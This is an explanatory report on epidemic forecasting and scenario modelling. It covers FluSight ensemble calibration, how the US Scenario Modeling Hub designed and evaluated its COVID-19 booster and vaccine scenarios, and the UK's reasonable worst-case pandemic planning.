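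| Season | Ensemble, 95% intervals, states | Baseline, 95% intervals, states |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 91% | 78% |

The baseline's method stayed the same, so its coverage is a rough guide to how difficult each season was. That coverage improved by ten points between the first season and the last, probably in part because the baseline's error record by then included the steep wave of 2022, so better models can't fully explain the ensemble's similar gain.

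Forecasts are still less reliable when admissions change quickly. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that coverage was lowest in the week admissions peaked. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that 90% intervals for two-week forecasts often had close to 90% coverage, but influenza coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected. Individual models still perform worse than ensembles. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found in its *season summary 2025* that most influenza models' 95% intervals were still too narrow.

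Machine-learned models have had mixed results. InfluPaint, which generates plausible influenza seasons and fills in the missing weeks, came ninth of 17 models in 2022–23. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that in 2024–25 InfluPaint came first of 36 on average WIS but 11th on relative WIS, with the hub's ensembles excluded. The model in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) did well at the start and end of the 2024–25 season but overshot the peak so badly that it finished behind the baseline. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons, though the CDC's ensemble was among the leaders.

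ERA's earlier result was retrospective, but in 2025–26 a revised system submitted forecasts to the hubs in real time, with only the data the other teams had. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of its AI-written programs consistently matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a respiratory virus most dangerous to infants and older people. Bracher and Funk add that it topped the leaderboards for all three. It did so even for RSV, despite having little past data to learn from. These results cover only overall accuracy in one season and don't show whether the intervals stayed reliable when admissions changed direction.

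The CDC's public forecasts have stayed close to the limits it reached in 2021. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), from October, predicted about 3,600 weekly hospital admissions, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800, only two weeks beyond the latest data. Its other headline figure was the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. Both measures depend less than case counts on how many people get tested, although the admissions figure includes only laboratory-confirmed cases.

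## Designing a set of scenarios

In the summer of 2022, US health officials had to decide whether to offer that autumn's COVID-19 boosters to all adults or only to people aged 50 and over. The better choice depended on the course of the epidemic that winter, which was too far ahead to forecast. The US Scenario Modeling Hub therefore projected the outcome of each choice both with and without a new variant arriving.

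### From a decision to four scenarios

Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, compare a set of scenarios to an experiment. Each scenario is a treatment, and the treatments differ in only one or two chosen factors, so any difference in the results has a known cause. Several of the Hub's organisers worked on the paper, and its advice and the Hub's practice together suggest eight steps:

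1. State the decision and who will make it.
2. List what could change the outcome. For the 2022 boosters, the list would include uptake, how well the new vaccine worked, how fast immunity faded, new variants and people's caution.
3. Separate what the decision-maker controls from what they don't. Officials could choose who was eligible for a booster, but not which variant came next.
4. Choose two factors as axes. A quick run of a simple model can show which ones matter most.
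5. Set a low and a high level on each axis.
6. Fix the other factors, or leave them to the modelling teams, and write down which.
7. Check that the teams' models can represent every scenario.
8. Publish while the decision-maker can still act on the results.

Two axes with two levels each give four scenarios, and 15 of the Hub's first 17 rounds used this two-by-two design. A third axis would double the number to eight, and five axes would give 32, too many for most teams to run or most readers to compare.

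The third step depends on who is deciding. The CDC can influence vaccine uptake through its recommendations, but a hospital has to plan for whatever uptake occurs. The Hub treated vaccination and distancing as policy choices until the spring of 2021. From May, it treated them as uncertainties because health agencies seemed resigned to whatever people chose to do.

Runge and colleagues classified the 17 rounds by their axes:

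| Axes | Main question | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two policies | Which combination works best? | 3 |
| A policy and an uncertainty | Does the best policy depend on something unknown? | 6 |
| Two uncertainties | What might happen, and what drives it? | 8 |

### Round 14, cell by cell

Round 14 addressed the booster question by crossing a policy, the booster campaign, with an uncertainty, a hypothetical new variant that appeared in the autumn in half the scenarios. *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023) explains that the wide campaign assumed adults would take boosters about as often as they take influenza vaccines. The table uses the fifty-week results in the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022), with the top right cell calculated by subtraction.

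| | Boosters from age 50 | Boosters for all adults |
|---|---|---|
| No new variant | 1.7 million hospital admissions and 230,000 deaths | About 1.35 million admissions and 187,000 deaths |
| New variant in autumn | In some models, a large peak in late autumn or winter | More than 15% fewer admissions and 10% fewer deaths than with boosters from age 50 |

The top row shows that, if no new variant appears, the wider campaign would reduce admissions by 348,000, about a fifth of the total, and deaths by 43,000. The bottom row shows that the campaign would also help if a variant did appear, so officials could choose it without predicting whether one would.

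Each column shows a hospital planner what a variant would add under a given campaign. The models disagreed about how much it would add, and some projected no significant extra peak. A planner therefore had reason to line up reserve staff for the winter, but not to hire them yet. Comparing diagonal cells, such as a narrow campaign with a variant and a wide campaign without one, is a mistake because the difference combines the effects of the campaign and the variant.

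The 95% interval for the admissions prevented by boosters ran from −64,000 to 759,000. Boosters are unlikely to put more people in hospital, so the negative lower end probably comes partly from how the projections were compared. Suppose a model gives equal chances to a mild year with 1 million admissions and a bad one with 3 million, and boosters cut either by 20%. Boosters then prevent 200,000 admissions in the mild year or 600,000 in the bad one. But if the analyst compares a mild year without boosters to a bad year with them, boosters seem to add 1.4 million. Runge and colleagues recommend matching simulation runs across scenarios, which they call pairing, but warn that this is difficult in epidemic models. Most Hub submissions contained only quantiles, which don't show which runs belong together.

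After the Hub presented these results to policymakers, it ran Round 15 to test whether releasing the boosters earlier would help. Loo and colleagues say that Round 14 supported the White House's push to get manufacturers to deliver the new vaccine in September instead of November, and that both rounds gave the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on vaccines, explicit evidence for recommending boosters to most of the population, not just people at high risk. This account, from people who ran the Hub, is good evidence that officials used the projections, but weaker evidence that the projections changed their decisions.

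### Round 9 and vaccines for children

ACIP had used the Hub's work before. In the autumn of 2021 it was considering vaccines for children aged 5 to 11, and Round 9 crossed that decision with a hypothetical variant 50% more transmissible than the viruses then circulating. Borchering, Mullany and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years*, give the projected benefit to people of all ages from November 2021 to mid-March 2022:

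| Prevented by vaccinating children | No new variant | More transmissible variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 430,000 (7.2%) | 860,000 (10.1%) |
| Hospital admissions | 47,000 (8.7%) | 93,000 (11.8%) |
| Deaths | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The Hub released the projections on 22 September, and ACIP recommended the vaccine on 2 November. According to Loo and colleagues, the committee used the results directly as evidence, including the finding that vaccination would help even without a new variant.

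In all six rounds that crossed a policy with an uncertainty, the same policy was best however the uncertainty was resolved. Runge and colleagues call this a relief for decision-makers, but wonder whether the Hub had chosen the most relevant uncertainties. Another likely reason is that the Hub measured only cases, admissions and deaths. More vaccination will almost always reduce these, so the wider programme does better in every scenario. Adding costs could change which policy is best. For example, a committee that thought vaccinating children was worthwhile only if it prevented at least 60,000 admissions would reject the programme without a variant and accept it with one.

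### Setting levels that bracket the truth

Levels bracket the truth if the real value falls between them. Runge and colleagues suggest using the ends of an 80% to 95% confidence interval where published estimates exist. Where they don't, designers can use optimistic and pessimistic expert judgements or surveys. The Hub, for example, used surveys of people's willingness to be vaccinated. If the aim is to find threats that nobody has prepared for, the levels should go beyond the usual interval.

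The choice between 80% and 95% intervals matters more when scenarios have two axes. If the two factors are independent and the levels on each axis come from an 80% interval, the levels will bracket the true values of both factors only 64% of the time, compared with 90% for 95% intervals.

Round 9 shows the drawback of setting levels far apart. Its two levels were no vaccination of young children and uptake at the pace of 12- to 17-year-olds, which would have given more than half of young children two doses by March 2022. Actual uptake was 26.3%, which fell between the levels, but a range that wide was almost certain to include it. ACIP also had no projection for the uptake that occurred. If the benefit rises in proportion to uptake, the projected 7.2% reduction in cases would have been less than 4%, even before Omicron weakened the vaccine's protection.

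A third level would have helped, and the Hub later began using three. *Scenario projections of COVID-19 burden in the US, 2024-2025* (2025) combines each of two rates of immune escape, the virus's growing ability to evade existing immunity, with each of three vaccine policies: no recommendation, a recommendation for people at high risk, and a recommendation for everyone eligible. The middle level shows how much of the benefit comes from vaccinating the people most likely to become seriously ill.

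Designers can also combine several factors on one axis. Round 2 had three policy factors (social distancing, masks and vaccine supply), which would have made eight combinations. The Hub kept only the most optimistic and the most pessimistic. This gave a wide range with little work, but it couldn't show which policy caused the difference between the two.

Round 11, the first on Omicron, combined factors more sensibly. One level paired high transmissibility with low immune escape, and the other paired low transmissibility with high immune escape. Either property could explain why Omicron was spreading so fast, but a variant with little of both would not have spread that fast.

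The levels assumed in a scenario can go out of date before publication. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub set Round 11's severity levels in December 2021, when there was little evidence. By 4 January 2022, it considered only the two low-severity scenarios plausible, and it released a revised round later that month.

### Comparing policies and preparing for surges

A planner comparing policies needs accurate differences between scenarios, and one preparing for a surge also needs accurate totals. If a model overestimates admissions by 30% in every scenario, the percentage that boosters prevent will still be correct, but a hospital that hires for the projected total will have too many staff.

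A set of scenarios for comparing policies can include one that nobody expects to happen. Round 1 included a scenario without vaccination, which was needed to measure the benefit of the vaccines the US had already authorised. Such a scenario doesn't help a hospital plan for the winter.

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) reports projections that 16 groups made in 2020 with 17 models. The groups projected what would happen in a typical US county of 100,000 people under four rules for reopening non-essential workplaces after 15 May. The models mostly ranked the rules in the same order but gave very different numbers of infections. In the combined projection, the median was 8,527 infections over six months if workplaces stayed closed and 48,100 if they all opened at once.

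The ranking was enough to show that tighter rules prevented more infections, but not whether they were worth the economic cost. A hospital manager needed the whole distribution, because staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak in cases led to similar median peaks in hospital demand but different risks of running out of beds. In a county with 200 beds, that risk was 11% with workplaces closed and 34% with the two-week rule.

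For surge planning, the most useful scenario is usually a bad but plausible one. Before the 2022–23 influenza season, the Hub's modellers examined combinations of vaccine impact and existing immunity. *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* reports that, with low immunity, peak hospital admissions could match those of the larger pre-pandemic seasons. Hospitals had seen little influenza for two years, so this result was useful even without a probability.

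### Speed, detail and freedom

Howerton and colleagues report that the Hub took two to ten weeks, and five on average, to publish projections after finalizing its scenarios. Unexpected variants arrived about 22 weeks into a round, so a five-week wait could use up almost a quarter of the time the scenarios stayed relevant. The Hub never published Round 10, on boosters and fading immunity, because Omicron emerged first.

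Some of the delay is worth accepting because discussion between rounds can reveal problems with the scenarios. Shea and colleagues collected projections on 15 June 2020, held a discussion on 24 June and collected revised projections on 12 July. The discussion showed that teams had counted the days of closure from different starting dates, so their first projections for the same policy disagreed. In several models, a rule to reopen when cases fell to 1% of their peak never took effect, so the organisers raised the threshold to 5%. They had tested the rule beforehand in their own model, which suggests that scenarios should be tested in several models with different structures.

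The study included only four reopening rules so that groups with slow models could take part. Testing more rules would have answered more questions, but with fewer models. If a decision can't wait, organisers can publish the first results as provisional and revise them after a discussion.

Organisers also have to decide how much to leave to the teams. Round 9 fixed the start date, children's vaccine uptake and the variant's transmissibility, but teams chose their own assumptions about seasons, behaviour, fading immunity and how well vaccines worked. Their values for protection against symptomatic Delta infection after two doses ranged from 60% to 95%.

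When modelling teams choose their own assumptions on disputed questions, the combined projection reflects real scientific disagreement. But that disagreement is hard to explain, and Borchering and colleagues couldn't identify which assumptions drove the differences between the nine models. Organisers should therefore fix everything that defines the scenarios, including the meaning of terms such as "closed", and let teams make their own assumptions about what scientists dispute. Each team should record its choices, as Shea and colleagues required.

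### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Hub didn't say how likely each of its four scenarios was. One argument for this is that some axes are policies, and telling ACIP that it had a 70% chance of recommending boosters for all adults would not have helped it decide. Another is that nobody had a reliable way to estimate the chance of a new variant with particular properties, so a probability might have looked better founded than it was. Designers also choose levels to be far apart, not to be equally likely. Climate scientists face similar problems, and the emissions scenarios behind the main international climate projections don't have probabilities either.

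One argument for assigning probabilities to scenarios is that the people who use them have to weigh them anyway, probably with less knowledge than the modellers have. A hospital manager, for example, can't hire staff for four different winters. Modellers also sometimes have evidence about which scenarios are more likely. When the Hub said that only two of its Omicron scenarios were still plausible, it was in effect giving the other two a probability close to zero.

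*Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) combined the four scenarios by taking the median of their values at each quantile, which treats the scenarios equally. Across ten rounds, the combined projections were well calibrated overall. The method also lets evaluators score a round without deciding which scenario came closest to reality.

Combining scenarios by taking the median of their interval limits can hide the surge that a planner most needs to see. Suppose the upper limits of four 95% intervals are 40,000 and 50,000 weekly admissions without a variant, and 90,000 and 120,000 with one. Their median is 70,000, which is below the upper limit of both scenarios with a variant. When a set isn't meant to bracket the uncertainty, Bay and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities instead or leaving some scenarios out. They also suggest that later versions could weight the scenarios.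 Runge and colleagues agree that a weighted set can become a proper forecast if its scenarios together cover the full uncertainty and modellers specify how likely each one is. Modellers can then update these weights as evidence arrives.

It is best to report the projections separately, with a range of probabilities for the uncertain axes and none for the policy axes. Often the range doesn't need to be narrow. In Round 9, vaccinating children was projected to prevent 47,000 admissions without a variant and 93,000 with one. For the committee that required an expected 60,000 prevented admissions, the programme would be worthwhile if the chance of such a variant was above about 28%. If experts' estimates ranged from 40% to 70%, all of them would be above that threshold, so the experts wouldn't need to agree on a number before the committee voted.

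## Testing scenario projections against what happened

Round 9 of the US Scenario Modeling Hub projected that vaccinating children aged 5 to 11 would prevent 47,000 hospital admissions if no new variant appeared. But Omicron appeared, and far fewer children got the vaccine than the projection assumed. Because none of the round's scenarios came true, we can learn little about whether the 47,000 estimate was right by comparing the projections with actual admissions.

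### Scenario error and model error

A projection can miss because its scenario did not happen, or because the model was wrong about what the scenario would lead to. Suppose two models project a winter's hospital admissions assuming that 70% of older people take a booster. In fact 60% do, and 12,000 people are admitted, whereas 9,000 would have been if uptake had reached 70%.

| | Projection for 70% uptake | Model error | Scenario error | Visible miss |
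|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9,000 | 0 | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| Model B | 12,000 | +3,000 | −3,000 | 0 |

On a chart, B looks perfect and A looks poor, although A is the better model. Howerton and Lessler (2025) argue in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* that evaluators should care most about model error, because officials base decisions on what models project for the stated scenarios. But calculating model error requires the figure of 9,000, which nobody can observe.

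### Plausible scenario-weeks

The Hub's own evaluation tried to keep scenario error small by scoring only the parts of each round that came close to reality. Howerton and colleagues examined the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022, in four steps:

1. They dropped all the weeks after a variant missing from the scenarios passed 50% of US infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks, and another 29 fell after the case and death data ended in March 2023.
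2. On each axis with usable data, they picked the level closest to what happened. For the early vaccine rounds, this was the level with the smallest gap in coverage in the last remaining week. For variants, they used later published estimates.
3. Where no data existed, as for compliance with distancing rules, they kept both levels and gave them equal weight.
4. They scored the remaining projections by coverage and WIS.

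In a round that crossed vaccine uptake with distancing, for example, the two scenarios whose assumed uptake was more accurate would be kept. The procedure left 292 weeks, 173 of them with two scenarios. In all, 31% of the combinations of week and scenario remained.

### How well the scenarios held up

The 14 rounds had 28 axes, and Howerton and colleagues found data to check 19 of them. The observed values fell between the two levels on 14 of the 19. For weekly vaccine uptake, they required this in at least half of the weeks. They report that at least one axis met this test in nine of the 14 rounds, although their round-by-round list shows ten.

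All five failures concerned vaccine uptake. Both uptake levels were too low in Round 7, and both were too high for the autumn 2022 boosters in Round 16. The levels for variants' transmissibility bracketed most later estimates in every round where a comparison was possible. Those variants were already circulating when the Hub wrote the scenarios, so it had early measurements.

Variants that no scenario included overtook seven of the 14 rounds. The median time before this happened was 16 weeks, so planners could rely on the scenarios for rather less time than the 22-week average suggests. From Round 13 the Hub always included a hypothetical immune-escape variant, and the evaluation treated these later rounds as valid throughout, partly because a generic variant is hard to contradict. No data existed to check the assumed levels of immune escape, so step 1 could not remove any weeks.

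### How well the projections scored

The Hub's ensemble was a linear opinion pool that left out the most extreme values. The table compares it with single models, the flat baseline, and the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, ensemble | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
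| Ensemble's WIS relative to the baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's WIS relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Pooling the models' projections into an ensemble roughly doubled coverage, the share of observations that fell within the projection intervals. The ensemble was among the three best performers in 39 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. Its intervals were still too narrow, even in weeks chosen because the scenarios matched what happened, although some of the shortfall in coverage may be due to remaining differences between the scenarios and actual conditions.

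The baseline was easy to beat because it was a flat line, which predicts poorly over months that contain whole waves. Yet in one round, the ensemble's case projections scored more than three times worse than the baseline.

Comparing the projections with four-week forecasts was a much harder test. A forecast for week 20 used data up to week 16, while the projection for that week was made at the start of the round. A hospital manager planning 20 weeks ahead could not have had that forecast, so the ensemble's worse performance mostly reflects the difficulty of predicting further ahead. The projections also had some advantage, because their scenarios were chosen after the fact, while the forecasters had only one attempt at each week.

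Howerton and colleagues also checked whether the projections got the direction of change right. They sorted two-week changes into increases, decreases and flat periods, with about a third of observations in each group. The ensemble's median was right 43% of the time, the same as the four-week forecasts and better than the 33% expected from guessing. But it correctly projected only 24% of increases, and for another 23% it projected a decrease.

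Pooling causes some of these misses. Suppose three models each project that weekly admissions will jump from 1,000 to 5,000 for one month, but one puts the wave in January, one in February and one in March. In every month two of the three models project 1,000, so the pool's median stays at 1,000 even though every model projects a wave. The pool's 95th percentile shows the risk better. It caught 46% of increases, but it also gave more false alarms. The upper limits or the separate models are therefore more useful to a planner who wants early warning.

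### Delta, Omicron and waning immunity

The ensemble had its worst scores in Rounds 6 and 7, when it missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Most estimates of Delta's transmissibility fell between the levels assumed in both rounds, and vaccine uptake also fell between the levels assumed in Round 6, so the error must have come mainly from something the scenarios did not vary. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in severity and in the time between successive infections, and that people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer.

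A team could have had exactly the right R and still projected a wave that was much too slow if it overestimated the time between infections. With R at 1.3, six weeks of growth multiplies infections about 13-fold at Alpha's average generation time of 4.35 days, and about 20-fold at Delta's 3.65.

Whether to call this model error depends partly on definition. Howerton and Lessler note that evaluators can treat a fixed assumption, such as a single value for vaccine effectiveness, as part of the scenario or as part of the model. They recommend deciding this when the scenarios are designed, so that nobody can later choose the definition that makes the models look better. The projections from Rounds 6 and 7 did correctly indicate that Delta was likely to cause a resurgence, and the projections improved in Round 9, when more was known about the variant.

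Rounds 11 and 12 covered the first Omicron wave, and the projections followed its weekly course closely for three months. Among the rounds not cut short by a variant, these were the only two in which the ensemble beat the four-week forecasts for both cases and admissions. Howerton and colleagues aren't sure why these rounds went so well, but note that early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios. Omicron also infected people despite earlier immunity, and behaviour was fairly stable, so differences between states mattered less than usual. The four-week forecasts were also easier to beat, because the Forecast Hub's case forecasts had their worst errors during Omicron.

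Round 13, the first after that wave, examined how fast immunity fades. The levels of waning it assumed bracketed later estimates, but the projections scored badly on every measure and quickly got worse further into the future. The models disagreed widely, even though the Hub had fixed the average duration of protection and the minimum it would fall to.

Those two numbers don't determine the shape of the decline. If protection lasts five months on average and people lose it at a constant rate, 45% have lost it after three months and 70% after six. If everybody keeps it for exactly five months, nobody has lost it after three months and everybody has after six. Some of the Hub's models were highly sensitive to this difference, and infections were so low when the teams fitted their models that recent data couldn't show which shape was right. The Hub could have prescribed the whole curve, but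 that would have made the models agree more without reducing the uncertainty about how protection declines.

Projections from the last three rounds, 14 to 16, scored well. They included further waves of roughly the right size but were less accurate about their timing.

### Does scoring the closest scenario work?

If the models were well calibrated and the evaluators picked the right scenarios, the scenarios judged closest to reality should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons, or 57%. Random picks would have succeeded roughly 38% of the time, since evaluators chose one of four scenarios in half the rounds and two of four in the other half. The evaluators' choices were therefore somewhat informative, but the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, like model B in the example above.

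Howerton and colleagues also compared scenarios with actual conditions only at the national level, although states differed and teams could decide how to apply national vaccine assumptions to each state. They counted the nearest available scenario as plausible, however far it was from those conditions.

Scoring the closest scenario also can't test the projected difference between scenarios, which a committee needs to choose a policy. In the booster example, raising uptake from 60% to 70% prevents 3,000 admissions. A model that put the benefit at only 1,000 could still project exactly the 12,000 admissions that occurred at 60% uptake. It would score perfectly but mislead the committee about the benefit of boosters.

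Howerton and Lessler tested the method in a simulation, where they could calculate what would have happened in every scenario. They invented 50 places whose vaccination coverage ended up between 30% and 50%, and had imperfect models project the size of an epidemic at 30% and at 50%. Scoring the nearer scenario gave biased estimates of model error, and the bias grew with the distance between assumed and actual coverage. Both had worked on the Hub's evaluation, and they now advise using its method only when the alternatives are impossible.

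### Rerunning the models

One alternative is to rerun each model with the true inputs. In the simulation, Howerton and Lessler gave every model the coverage that each place actually reached and compared the result with that place's epidemic. Because coverage varied between places, they could fit a curve relating a model's error to coverage and use it to estimate the model's error at 30% and 50%. Another option, which doesn't require rerunning the epidemic models, is to fit a statistical model to the real outcomes across places, use it to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50% coverage, and compare the original projections with those estimates.

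Both methods were more accurate than scoring the nearer scenario. The rerun method reproduced the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 tests, and the statistical method in 10 of 20. The statistical method also required information on how fast the disease spread in each place.

Howerton and Lessler still prefer the statistical method in most cases, because reruns require modellers to ignore everything they have learned since the original projections. A team that knows how large the Delta wave was will find it hard to rebuild its June 2021 model without using that knowledge. Hubs could avoid the problem by archiving runnable copies of the models, or by collecting projections at many input values from the start.

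Neither method would help much with the Hub's hardest cases, because both need places that differ on the axis in question, and a new variant reaches every state within weeks. The simulated models also had roughly the right structure and made single-number projections without intervals.

Attempts to test scenario projections against what happened have been partial. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* proposes testing the models used by SAGE, the UK's scientific advisory group, by giving them the actual changes in factors such as people's movements. It argues that these models should at least match simple trend models, but SAGE never ran this kind of test.

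Modellers at the Institut Pasteur in Paris compared the Omicron scenarios they had published on 7 January 2022 with what happened. In *Comparaison des projections réalisées pour évaluer l’impact d’Omicron*, Andronico, Tran Kiem and colleagues (2022) found that events had followed the scenario in which French people cut their contacts by 20%.

| | Projected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, 1 December to 11 February | 121,000 | 118,000 |
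| Peak daily admissions | 2,650 on 21 January | 2,600 on 24 January |
| Peak ward beds | 18,000 on 24 January | 19,900 on 30 January |
| Peak critical-care beds | 4,040 on 22 January | 3,980, 11 days earlier |

The agreement is impressive but somewhat overstates how accurate the projection was, because the total includes more than five weeks that had already passed when the scenarios came out. The modellers also identified the 20% scenario from the admissions data, without measuring contacts separately, so the match can't show that both the assumption and the model were right.

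The model projected too few ward beds, probably because it assumed that Omicron patients would stay six days. When Andronico and colleagues reran it with eight days, the projected peak was about the right size, though still slightly too early. But they chose eight days by looking at the bed counts, and a stricter test would have taken the length of stay from patients' records.

Cornell University compared the projections behind its decision to reopen in autumn 2020 with what happened. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* reports that infections stayed close to the central scenario, and well below the pessimistic one, for almost the whole semester. The modellers then used parameters estimated from later data to redo the projections for virtual teaching, the option Cornell had rejected. The new projections give a better estimate of how virtual teaching would have gone than the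 original ones did, but any mistake in the model's structure affects both.

In the summer of 2020, Houdroge and colleagues projected diagnosed cases in 72 places for mid-September to the end of October, under five scenarios about restrictions. Actual cases fell between their lower and upper bounds in only 27 places. Of the 17 factors tested, only a correct assumption about future policy significantly predicted success. It multiplied the odds by 15, though this estimate is very rough, with a 95% range from 2 to 209. At 15 times the odds, a projection with a 25% chance of success under the wrong policy would have about an 83% chance under the right one.

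### Sweden, the European hub and later seasons

The Public Health Agency of Sweden published scenarios for infections from December 2020 to March 2023. In *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic*, Darabi, Galanis and colleagues (2025) compared 27 of these scenarios with reported cases, using an error measure based on the timing of the peak, the total number of cases, and the rates of rise and fall. They classed nine scenarios as similar to reality, and seven of the 11 rounds of scenarios included at least one of those nine.

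The result depends on the cut-off, which they set at 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly by matching it to their own visual judgement of which curves looked similar. A cut-off of 0.50 would have passed six rounds, and one of 0.60 would have passed eight. They did not check whether each scenario's assumptions came true, so the count mixes scenario error with model error. The agency gave no intervals, so calibration cannot be tested.

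In five of the seven successful rounds, the mildest scenario was among the matches, so the scenarios in those rounds, at least, leaned towards the severe side. Delta made the fourth round's assumptions outdated, and the agency replaced that round within a month instead of the usual two. Quick replacement is probably the best response to a failed assumption, since scoring an outdated scenario later doesn't make it useful.

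The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub tried to keep its projections useful for longer without requesting new ones. From mid-2022 it collected up to 100 simulated epidemics from each model for every scenario. Each simulation follows one epidemic over time, so users can see when waves peak and how many cases accumulate, which the usual week-by-week quantiles don't show.

In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) reweighted simulations from the July 2022 round for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain as new data arrived. They gave more weight to the simulations that had been closest so far, whatever scenario they came from, so one with an average error of 50 cases counted twice as much as one with an error of 100. Across all the weekly updates, the median relative WIS was 0.99, almost no gain over equal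 weights. It fell to 0.77 when they used all 31 weeks of data, but that probably reflects fit to past data more than predictive skill, because no later weeks remained to test the weights on.

Bay and colleagues found good calibration after combining all four scenarios. This result applies to the scenarios and the models together, so it can't show whether a model would be right if one particular scenario happened.

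Long-range projections have also been inaccurate for other respiratory infections, which returned at unusual times after restrictions ended. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* (2025) compares four Norwegian scenarios with actual admissions of children up to age five. The scenario that assumed a return to pre-pandemic patterns projected a monthly peak of 915 admissions in January 2022, but the actual peak was 1,810, in November 2021. Another scenario projected 1,763 admissions in January, close to the size of the actual peak. Admissions had fallen to 359 by then, so hospitals relying on that scenario would have prepared for the peak two months late.

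*Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* reports that the first round of US influenza scenarios, in September 2022, pointed to more hospital admissions than in recent seasons. That was correct, but predicting a rise was an easier test because it was the natural guess after two years with little influenza.

Stable conditions probably help long-range projections more than any improvement in method. *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* (2025) checks a UK model that projected up to a year ahead. The model's earlier projections of COVID-19 deaths were too low by a factor of two, while its projection for the year to October 2024 was within 20% of the actual number. By then the UK had no restrictions to lift, and its population had extensive immunity.

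COVID-19 has not settled into a simple winter pattern. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar et al., 2025) reports projections for the three viruses together that ranged from 31% fewer admissions than the previous season to 55% more, depending on variants and vaccination. The projections captured the combined winter peak but missed COVID-19's several waves. They were good enough for deciding how many winter beds to prepare, but not when to offer a COVID-19 booster.

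## How health agencies used planning scenarios

Before 2020, British emergency planners wrote one severe scenario for each danger facing the country and prepared for that scenario. The US Scenario Modeling Hub instead gave officials several scenarios at a time.

### The reasonable worst case

The UK government keeps a classified list of the most serious emergencies it might face, now called the National Security Risk Assessment, and describes each one through a reasonable worst-case scenario. Baroness Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, explains how officials chose these scenarios. Each had to be challenging but plausible, representative enough to plan from, and sufficiently likely. In 2014 and 2016, planners dropped any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019, the cutoff was 1 in 100,000 over one to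 two years.

The scenario told departments and local services what to have ready. For infectious diseases, the assessments contained only two:

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

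The estimated influenza death toll rose by 70,000 between 2016 and 2019, but deaths were 2.5% of the number ill in both estimates. The increase therefore seems to come from a larger population figure, not from new evidence about influenza.

The UK's COVID-19 death toll fell between the two scenarios' figures of 200 and 820,000. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, an article from the BMA, the UK doctors' union, puts the toll at 230,000. However, the range was so wide that almost any death toll would have fallen within it.

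### What the influenza scenario left out

Each scenario included an assumption about the response. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict, so half the population fell ill whatever the government did. The other scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak after a couple of thousand cases. Neither scenario covered a new virus that could spread as widely as influenza but be slowed by testing, tracing and distancing.

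The small scenario was based on SARS, a coronavirus that caused a limited outbreak in 2002–03. The expert committee behind the scenario had warned in 2013 that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak like SARS. Hallett calls the health department's decision to rely on SARS alone a significant error, because it implied that a new disease would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

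Influenza was also a poor guide to which tools would work against COVID-19. According to the Inquiry's report on government decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), influenza has a generation time of two to three days, and many infected people have no symptoms. With influenza, contact tracers have little time to act before the next round of infections. The original COVID-19 virus had a generation time of about five days, which gave them a better chance. A country that had prepared only for influenza had little reason to build a tracing system that could handle thousands of cases a day.

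Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, told the Inquiry that planning on the assumption of mass illness was a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, said he half agreed. He thought planners had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan in case everything else failed. Whitty seems right. The unmitigated scenario was useful for estimating how much hospital and mortuary capacity would be needed, but planners were wrong not to have a second scenario in which the government tried to prevent the deaths.

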